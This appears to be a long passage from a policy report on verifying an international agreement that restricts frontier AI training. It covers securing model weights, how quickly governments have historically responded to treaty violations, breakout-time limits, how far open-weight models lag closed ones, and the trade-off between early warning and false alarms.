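- Anthropic introduced a stronger security standard, ASL-3, in 2025. That May, Anthropic narrowed the standard's scope to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working under a state's influence. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company now treats Level 4 as a recommendation for the whole industry, while keeping its existing protections.
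- Google DeepMind describes strict access controls and encrypted processing in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), without claiming a particular level.
- Another developer, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, promises measures based on RAND's advice once its models show dangerous abilities.

None of these statements is a claim to meet Level 4 or 5. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops, though this was becoming less common. A custodian would have to find all these copies before taking charge of a model.

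A custodian must also protect the weights from their owner and the host government, not only from the outsiders that companies normally guard against. RAND mostly assumes that foreign spies are trying to steal the weights unnoticed, and warns that protecting them is much harder where a state's own intelligence services use their power against companies at home. Scher and Thiergart add that other states would need to be able to verify the protection, and that security against the most capable states could take many years to develop.

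Custody has no purpose for weights that are already public, and RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that anyone can download. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer can't withdraw access to a downloaded copy, and an international agency couldn't either. Custody of a stronger model would still be worthwhile, but only until someone published weights with the same capabilities.

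## What can other states still do after a prohibited run has finished?

Other states can rarely stop the first quick use of a finished model, such as a cyberattack, because they usually take longer to agree on a response than the owner needs to act. They can still limit how widely the owner runs the model, delay its successor and prepare for uses that take months or years to carry out. Late detection is therefore much less useful than early detection, but it is of almost no use only against some threats.

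### How long governments have taken to respond

The closest precedents for R, the time from discovery to action, are nuclear and chemical cases. Inspectors gather evidence, a governing board decides whether it amounts to a violation, and the board or the UN Security Council decides what to do. Most of the dates below come from Heinonen's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), written for the UN research institute UNIDIR; the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026); and *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), a decision by members of the OPCW, which enforces the chemical weapons ban.

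| Case | First evidence | Finding | First collective action | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Syria, chemical stockpile | August 2013, sarin attack near Damascus | None; Syria declared its weapons | 27 September 2013, order to destroy them | About 5 weeks |
| Iraq, nuclear programme | May 1991 | 18 July 1991 | August 1991, Council resolution | About 3 months |
| Iran, secret nuclear sites | August 2002 | 24 September 2005 | 31 July 2006, binding demand | Nearly 4 years |
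| North Korea, secret enrichment | October 2002 | 12 February 2003 | 14 October 2006, sanctions | 4 years |
| Syria, sarin and chlorine attacks | March 2017 | 8 April 2020 | 21 April 2021, loss of voting rights | 4 years |
| Syria, secret reactor | June 2008 | 9 June 2011 | None | – |
| Iran, unexplained uranium traces | November 2019 | 12 June 2025 | None by September 2026 | – |

The contested cases took about four years to lead to collective action, or never did. North Korea tested its first bomb five days before the UN Security Council imposed sanctions. In the nuclear cases, governments disagreed about what to do. Doubts about the facts don't explain most of the delay, since UNIDIR found that no member state had openly challenged the IAEA's technical findings. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Council, for the first time in 20 years according to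 ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). In *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Arms Control Association expects no action, because Russia and China opposed the move and can veto any resolution.

The two quick cases had unusual causes. Iraq had just lost a war, and the Council had given inspectors wide powers there in April 1991. In 2013 the United States was threatening air strikes on Syria, and American officials had spent the previous year working out how to destroy its chemical weapons.

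An agreement can also fix a penalty in advance. The 2015 deal with Iran included a "snapback" procedure for restoring UN sanctions, which no veto could block. Britain, France and Germany started it on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned 30 days later. But Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since July 2019, so the three governments had waited six years to use it.

Individual governments have sometimes acted much faster by using force. Israel bombed Syria's reactor nine months before the IAEA's board first heard about it, and attacked Iran the day after the board's finding in June 2025.

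A first case involving AI would probably be slow. Chemical inspectors rely on accepted scientific methods and agreed criteria for judging compliance from the results (UNIDIR, 2023). There is no equally established test for how much computing was used to train a finished model. A reasonable planning range for R is about one month if there is an automatic penalty that governments are willing to use, three months under exceptional pressure, and four years or more if the major powers disagree.

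### The responses that remain

The times for sanctions come from the cases above. The other times are rough judgments, because nobody seems to have published a measurement of how fast a state could shut down a rival's chips or protect its own networks.

| Response | What it achieves | Time after discovery | What defeats it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shutting down chips that run the model | Fewer copies | Hours for chips rented abroad; days for a prepared air strike; about a month by agreed procedure | Hidden chips |
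| Stopping post-training and the next run | A weaker model and a later successor | The same | Post-training that is already over; better algorithms |
| Hardening likely targets | Fewer successful attacks | Days for urgent repairs, months for new encryption | Unknown flaws; intruders already inside |
| Supervised custody | Control of the surrendered copy | Months, if the owner cooperates | A second copy |
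| Sanctions | A cost to the owner; fewer new chips | A month if automatic, otherwise years | Vetoes; an owner willing to pay |
| Ending one's own restraint | A comparable model | About 4 months | A rival whose lead keeps growing |

Shutting down a cluster does much more to delay the next model than to stop the present one. Suppose the state in the earlier example loses its 29,000 training chips but has 1,000 hidden ones. It can still run 1,000–2,000 copies of the model, more than enough to spy on selected ministries. If the model still needs a reinforcement-learning run of 1.3 million chip-hours (the earlier estimate for MiMo-V2.6), that would take 54 days on the hidden chips. Repeating the original 90-day pretraining run on them would take about seven years.

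Better algorithms would shorten those seven years. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a state that waited two years before starting would need less than ten months on the same 1,000 chips. Scher and colleagues also warn that once a model can do catastrophic harm just by running, an agreement has to control inference as well as training, which requires more invasive inspections.

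How other states shut down the chips affects what they can do next. After the attacks of June 2025, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. After an air strike on a data centre, other states could likewise lose the inspectors they need to find the remaining chips. Refusing to renew the licences of chips that stop working without them would be less destructive, but the owner would have to install such chips before breaking the agreement.

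Hardening computer systems against attack has the shortest political delay because a government can act alone and on suspicion, without accusing anyone. It can disconnect critical equipment from the internet, install overdue security updates and search its networks for intruders. Scher and colleagues think defenders may eventually be able to protect all critical computer systems, but expect a period when AI can attack these systems but has not yet helped secure them.

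Supervised custody works best when a government has changed its mind. Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear programme. By March 2004 the IAEA's board had commended its cooperation, and Libya sent most of its undeclared enrichment equipment to the United States. In Syria, inspectors appeared to have overseen the end of the chemical weapons programme by 2016, but according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, investigators later showed that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. A drive holding a copy of a model is much easier to hide than a chemical arsenal. A surrendered copy would still be useful, because other states could run it to find and repair flaws in their own software.

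Sanctions take longer to have an effect than to impose. Fred Iklé, who later headed the US arms control agency, asked in 1961 what should follow when one state catches another cheating. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recounts that Iklé expected sanctions to influence cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and thought the injured states would struggle to keep them up. Some penalties are also mild. In 2021, states voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, according to Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*, but Syria lost only its right to vote and hold office there. A ban on selling chips to an AI developer would matter more, but it would mainly affect the developer's future models.

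A state can also drop its own restraint and train a matching model. If it had the chips and data ready, this would take roughly the 90 days of pretraining in the earlier example plus a month of further work. Iklé called steps that only restore the earlier balance "restorative" and doubted that they would deter anyone, because a cheat who expects no worse than a return to equality has little to lose ("heads you lose, tails we're even"). He therefore also wanted punitive steps, such as a military build-up that would leave the cheat worse off.

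Governments faced this choice in 2014, when the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. An article republished by the Carnegie Endowment (2014) opposed leaving the treaty and recommended better equipment for detecting and tracking cruise missiles in Eastern Europe. War on the Rocks' *How to Respond to Russian Violations of the INF Treaty* argued that continuing to respect a limit that the other side has broken damages arms control itself. Both favored denying Russia any benefit from the violation. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

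For AI, the case for defences seems stronger at first, because a second dangerous model does not protect anyone from the first. The second model could help find and repair software flaws, but a government might get the same help from a permitted model without giving up the agreement.

### Three illustrations

In each illustration, a state finishes a prohibited run on 1 March and other states find out on 21 March, so D is 20 days. The values of U, which include the time for any further training the model needs, are invented but fall within the ranges estimated earlier.

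| Illustration | U | Response | R | D + R | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Large spying campaign | 42 days | Urgent repairs to key networks | 14 days | 34 days | In time, 8 days to spare |
| 1. Large spying campaign | 42 days | Shutdown of the training cluster | 30 days | 50 days | 8 days late |
| 1. Large spying campaign | 42 days | Training a matching model | 120 days | 140 days | 14 weeks late |
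| 2. Biological weapon | 15 months | Shutdown of the training cluster | 30 days | 50 days | In time, but probably ineffective |
| 2. Biological weapon | 15 months | Council action at the pace of Iraq in 1991 | 3 months | Under 4 months | In time, 11 months to spare |
| 2. Biological weapon | 15 months | Council action at the pace of Iran in 2002–2006 | 4 years | Just over 4 years | Nearly 3 years late |
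| 3. Armed force reorganised around AI | 5 years | Training a matching model | 120 days | 140 days | In time, over 4 years to spare |
| 3. Armed force reorganised around AI | 5 years | Council action at the pace of Iran in 2002–2006 | 4 years | Just over 4 years | In time, 11 months to spare |

*Illustration 1: cyber.* The campaign reaches its full effect on 12 April, though the first break-ins may come weeks earlier. Urgent repairs finish on 4 April and protect the systems they cover. The shutdown on 20 April is too late to prevent the campaign, but it leaves fewer copies available to continue it. A shutdown would have to take less than 22 days to be in time, which would require either a faster procedure than snapback or a government prepared to use force.

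*Illustration 2: biology.* The state needs until June of the following year. Closing its training cluster in April would be early enough but achieve little, because two hidden servers can run enough copies to advise a laboratory. Other states would do better to inspect the laboratories, restrict sales of specialised equipment and prepare their hospitals. Whether inspectors arrive in time depends almost entirely on politics, since they would have 11 months to spare at the Iraqi pace but be nearly three years late at the Iranian pace.

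*Illustration 3: military.* Even the slow Council acts before the reorganised force is ready. Other states also have time to train their own models, buy defences and watch the new factories being built. However, this margin depends on the choice of weapon. If the state wanted only large numbers of new drones and needed three years to get them, the Council would again act too late.

### When late detection is worth least

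The claim is strongest for a model that rapidly improves AI itself. In the earlier invented example, AI speeds up both research and pretraining, and the next three models take about 60, 37 and 23 days, so all three would be ready by day 120. A rival that finished a copy of the first model on day 140 would be three generations behind. Daley makes the related point that warning is most attractive when neither side expects a small lead to become permanent.

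Even then, a late response could work if it disabled the chips quickly. A shutdown on day 50 would come ten days before the first successor was ready. If other states learned of the run 20 days later, they would miss that chance. They would also fail if the model found training methods so efficient that the violating state could continue on hidden chips. This is a serious possibility for later models, but those of 2026 still seem too weak at inventing training methods.

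Publishing the weights would defeat more of the responses. Taking custody of the original copy would achieve nothing, and shutting down the owner's cluster would not affect people who had downloaded the model. Other states could only harden their own systems and restrict chips everywhere. Since uploading the weights takes only hours, an owner could also threaten to publish them if anyone imposed sanctions. Other states might then hesitate to use even the responses that could still work in time.

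### When late detection is worth most

Late detection is most useful against a model that needs many chips and slow physical work to do harm. A site with 29,000 H100s is large enough to find in satellite images. If the model is dangerous only when tens of thousands of copies work together, its owner can't easily move it to a few hidden servers. If it also needs new factories, other states have years to respond and more evidence for persuading reluctant governments.

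The nuclear record offers some support for the idea that late discovery can be early enough. Early IAEA inspections repeatedly missed secret sites, but Baker found that outsiders discovered the associated weapons programmes, or the states abandoned them, before any had produced a bomb. Building a bomb took years, so other states often still had time to act. Baker adds that Iraq came close to producing one. The nuclear record is also a poor precedent for a dangerous use of an AI model that takes only weeks.

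Late detection can also deter violations. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of discovery deters a state only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. A government that expects to lose its training cluster and its supply of new chips might decide against a secret run, even if it could use the model for a month before anyone reacted. This works only if the threat is credible, and six years of hesitation, as with snapback, would deter few governments.

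### How the argument holds up

The argument for "nearly worthless" had three premises and a conclusion:

1. *Anyone who holds the weights can copy them.* This is true, but a copy is useful only to someone with chips to run it.
2. *A state cannot prove that it has deleted every copy.* This is true of any run that nobody watched from the start. It undermines custody but has no effect on hardening, and it weakens a shutdown only if the state also has chips elsewhere.
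3. *U is shorter than R.* This is usually true for hacking, and for codebreaking once a practical attack exists, except against hardening or a shutdown that governments have prepared. It is usually false for large military changes. For biological weapons it could go either way, depending mostly on how quickly governments agree.
4. *So detection after completion is nearly worthless.* This doesn't follow in general. It is close to true for a model whose owner publishes it, and for fast attacks on unprepared targets. In most other cases, late detection still gives governments a chance to delay the next model and to prevent the slower uses of this one.

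## How early must an agreement raise the alarm?

For fast uses of a model, such as hacking, other states usually have to raise the alarm while the prohibited run is still going on. The condition D + R < U means that D must be less than U − R. If the model becomes usable one to five weeks after the run ends (U) and governments take one to three months to respond (R), the latest useful alarm falls between 5 days after the run ends and 83 days before it ends. In a 90-day run, 83 days before the end is in the first week. If governments need four years to respond, as they did in several nuclear cases, no signal from the run itself can come early enough.

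### What other states could see, and when

A secret run can leave traces long before it produces weights. The table uses the earlier example of a 90-day run on 29,000 chips. The lead times are rough judgments, except for the length of the run.

| Stage | Possible signal | Time before the weights exist | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buying chips | Sales and customs records, gaps in inventories | A year or more | Commercial growth |
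| Building the data centre | Satellite images, new power lines and cooling equipment | Several months to two years | A permitted data centre |
| Hiring and trial runs | Whistleblowers, undeclared smaller runs | Weeks to months | Permitted research |
| Pretraining | Power use, chip records, network traffic | Up to 90 days | Serving customers |
| Post-training | Chip records, whistleblowers | None, but perhaps one to five weeks before first use | Serving customers |

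The signs that give the most warning are also the easiest to give an innocent explanation for, because nearly every large data centre starts with a big order of chips. A state that trains on chips it already owns, in a building it already uses, gives no warning at the first two stages.

Hiding a new data centre can lengthen the warning time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) estimates that one deep underground takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, which adds several years.

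Some monitoring could start without a treaty. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). One of the most practical was a database of public information. The IAEA's version collects news, company announcements and scientific papers twice a day, and analysts check the results. Independent researchers could build one for AI that also covers chip shipments. Full inventories of the hardware in each data centre would reveal more, but Krawec rates them much less feasible for now because no international body has the power to demand them.

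MIRI's draft treaty would create such a body. Each member state would send it an updated list of its chip clusters at least every 90 days and give it at least 14 days' notice of any planned chip move. A 90-day-old list could miss an entire 90-day run, so Scher and colleagues also want inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips.

### Setting the limit by breakout time

An agreement can also gain time by limiting how close any state may get to dangerous AI. A proposal published online in September 2026 borrows this idea from the 2015 Iran deal. It would set the permitted level of AI low enough that a skilled, well-funded team starting from there would need two to three years to reach a dangerous level. It defines a model as dangerous if it can improve AI without human help or help people carry out biological attacks.

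The proposal aims for as much as three years because the estimate could be badly wrong, and even one year would give governments time to react. It treats the best models of September 2026 as already too close to danger, and would require destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. If somebody leaked a more efficient training method, the body in charge could lower the limit and order the destruction of the strongest permitted models. If somebody published the weights of a model above the limit, the body could reduce the number of chips each owner may hold.

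The main difficulty is measuring the interval. Enriching uranium takes a known amount of work, so inspectors can calculate a breakout time from the number of centrifuges. MIRI says nobody knows how much training a dangerous model requires. The usual forecasting method predicts how well a larger model will guess the next fragment of text, which is hard to translate into an ability such as designing a virus. The method also assumes that algorithms and data stay the same. A supervised team could try to build a dangerous model and time how long it took, but if it succeeded, it would have built the model the agreement forbids.

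The interval would also shrink. As an invented example, suppose that three years consist of 18 months of research and 18 months of training on whatever chips a violator could gather.

| What changes | Research | Training | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 18 months | 18 months | 36 months |
| Permitted AI doubles the speed of research | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| In addition, a leaked method makes training 3 times as efficient | 9 | 6 | 15 |
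| The leaked method makes training 7.2 times as efficient instead | 9 | 2.5 | 11.5 |

Scher and colleagues use an estimate in which ordinary progress yields a threefold gain in about one year. The same source attributes a 7.2-fold gain to a single invention, the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Both the September proposal and MIRI's draft would therefore restrict research on better algorithms. But a state could discover such a method in secret, and the official estimate could then be years out of date without anyone else knowing.

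Removing AI chips is a more reliable way to lengthen breakout time. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft, which leaves existing chips in use, might let a state break out quickly. They think a violator might need a decade or more to break out if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them. They chose the looser version so people could keep using existing AI.

Breakout time is a sensible basis for choosing limits because negotiators would have to consider how quickly a permitted model could become a forbidden one, though the number they agreed on would be mostly a guess.

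### Where a violator would start

Destroying closed models cannot set a violator back further than the best open-weight model, which anyone may already have downloaded. Epoch AI estimates that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones.

For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score on its index, which combines many tests. It then found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that model, and counted the days since. The method is lenient toward open models, because it counts one as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of recalculations with resampled test results. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three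 months.

Other estimates differ partly because they compare different things:

- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on how long a task models can complete.
- Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, timed how long open models took to match the first leading models built to work as agents.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looks back from a single day, 3 December 2026, when the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro.
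- CAISI (2026) tested one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.
- Two estimates cover only hacking. One comes from the UK's AI Security Institute and the other from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Mozilla | Long tasks | 4.4 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Work as an agent | 4.8 and 6 months |
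| CAISI | General | 8 months |
| AI Security Institute | Narrow hacking tasks | 4–5 months |
| Barry | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The shorter figures are probably too low. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on tests with secret questions, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. Closed developers also keep some of their best models private. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, a strong open-weight model from July 2026, was significantly weaker at hacking than the newest closed models (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). But the lag in hacking seems to be shrinking from the 6 to 10 months that the AI Security Institute estimated from internal tests in 2025.

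A planner might therefore assume that any violator starts three to eight months behind the best released models. Catching up could take longer than that, because open developers have had leading models to copy and a violator might not. It could also be faster if a state had prepared in secret. Either way, destroying closed models would remove only some months of progress, so most of a two- to three-year margin would have to come from restricting chips and research.

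### MIRI's draft limits

MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain a dangerous one. Its draft therefore limits training computation. The times in the table assume that chips run at half their theoretical speed. They would be 2.5 times as long at the 20% assumed in earlier examples.

| Size of run, in FLOP | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
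| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² | No report | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Report, approval and monitoring | Up to 2 years |
| Post-training above 10²³ | Ban | More than 73 days |
| Any training above 10²⁴ | Ban | More than 2 years |

These limits are low. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars, and DeepSeek-V3 took three times as much computation. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a Californian law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶. MIRI set its limits low partly because better algorithms will make a run of any given size more capable by the time an agreement takes effect.

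A low limit also triggers the alarm earlier. The 90-day run in the earlier example performs about 10²⁴ operations a day, so it would break MIRI's limit at the end of its first day. Under a limit of 5 × 10²⁵, the same run would stay legal until day 50. But violations of a low limit are harder to detect, because a cluster of 1,000 chips could reach 10²⁴ operations in about a month, and a site of that size is difficult to find.

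Post-training has its own limit because of the models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of them were open-weight. Scher and colleagues think it is feasible to stop large modifications to these models, but not to stop people from running them. The draft therefore treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. Without this rule, a state could take an open-weight model and add almost 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning without breaking the ban.

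DeepSeek's further training for R1 would fall close to MIRI's limit. It took 147,000 chip-hours, or roughly 0.5–2 × 10²³ FLOP if the chips ran at 5–20% of their theoretical speed. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, the model on which Cursor built Composer 2.5, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If Cursor's own training made up 85% of the total compute behind Composer 2.5, it used about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 300 times the limit. The rule would thus prohibit the kind of work that brought public weights close to the leading models of spring 2026.

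For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data before starting. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing and check that it used only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model's abilities looked worrying.

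### Checks during the run, and the threat of sabotage

Daley wants evidence to arrive while training is still under way. Under this scheme, AI companies and cloud providers would keep records that they can't secretly alter, and chips might use cryptography to confirm how much work they had done without revealing the details. A jointly run secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories. If they didn't match, it could request access to the site under a fast challenge procedure. To ease the fear of spying, Daley also wants the inspected state to be able to check exactly what inspectors collected and kept. Daley concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government.

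Hendrycks and colleagues rely on threats instead of a treaty. They argue that no major power would let a rival gain a decisive lead in AI, so any power that tries should expect the others to disable its project before it nears completion. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The responses they describe escalate from spying to secret tampering that makes training go wrong, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, physical strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

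Sabotage could make R very short, because a government can prepare it in advance and needs nobody's vote. It could also delay a project without a public accusation, because training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons and the victim may mistake tampering for a fault. But a government can only sabotage a project it has found, and sabotage is much less useful once copies of the weights have left the site. The threat of sabotage also gives states a reason to hide their projects better. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections, partly to prevent attacks on data centres that are only serving customers.

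### Less time means weaker evidence

Suppose one of 100 large data centres is carrying out a prohibited training run from 1 January to 31 March, and the model will be ready for use 25 days later, on 25 April. All the numbers here are invented. Inspectors always have a 90% chance of flagging that site, but they raise fewer false alarms as evidence accumulates. In January they have only satellite images and power readings, and they wrongly flag 10% of the other 99 sites. By late March, chip records and interviews have cut this rate to 1%. By mid-April, when the model is finished and people are talking, the rate is 0.1%.

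| R | Alarm needed before | Innocent sites flagged, on average | Chance that a flagged site is guilty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 days | 15 April, 15 days after completion | 0.1 | 90% |
| 30 days | 26 March, 5 days before completion | 1 | 48% |
| 90 days | 25 January, 65 days before completion | 10 | 8% |

The January figure is 0.9 / (0.9 + 9.9), or about 8%, because inspectors would flag an average of 0.9 guilty sites and 9.9 innocent ones. Governments that need 90 days to respond would have to start acting when a flagged site is probably innocent. If there were 1,000 data centres and only one violator, the chance that a site flagged in January is guilty would fall below 1%.

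Whether they should act anyway depends on how much harm the response could do. Let *L* be the harm a timely response to a real violation prevents, and *F* the harm the same response does to an innocent state. If the chance of guilt is *p*, acting is worthwhile when *p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*). If *L* is 20 times *F*, the threshold is about 5%, so even the January evidence is enough. If the response is an air strike that could start a war, *F* may be as large as *L*, which would raise the threshold to 50%. Even the late March evidence would fall just short of that.

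A quick inspection does much less harm than a strike, and it improves the evidence. Suppose inspectors visit every site flagged on 25 January within two weeks, again catch 90% of violators, and wrongly accuse only 1% of the innocent. If the two checks make independent mistakes, a site that fails both has about an 89% chance of being guilty. Other states would know this by 8 February, 76 days before the model is ready, which leaves time for a 30-day response but not a 90-day one. However, about one violator in five would pass at least one of the checks. Some innocent states would also have to open their most sensitive sites to rivals each year, and they would tolerate this only if inspections revealed little beyond whether they had broken the agreement.

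How many false alarms to accept is a political choice. Daley recalls that during the test-ban talks, experts knew a state could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban stressed how easy this might be, supporters stressed how hard it would be to do unnoticed, and both could cite real science. In a dispute over AI, governments would not know the error rates assumed in the example above. Daley therefore wants American and Chinese specialists to start testing detection methods together before either government commits to a position. Scientists took two decades to do this for nuclear tests, and Daley thinks there will not be that much time for AI.
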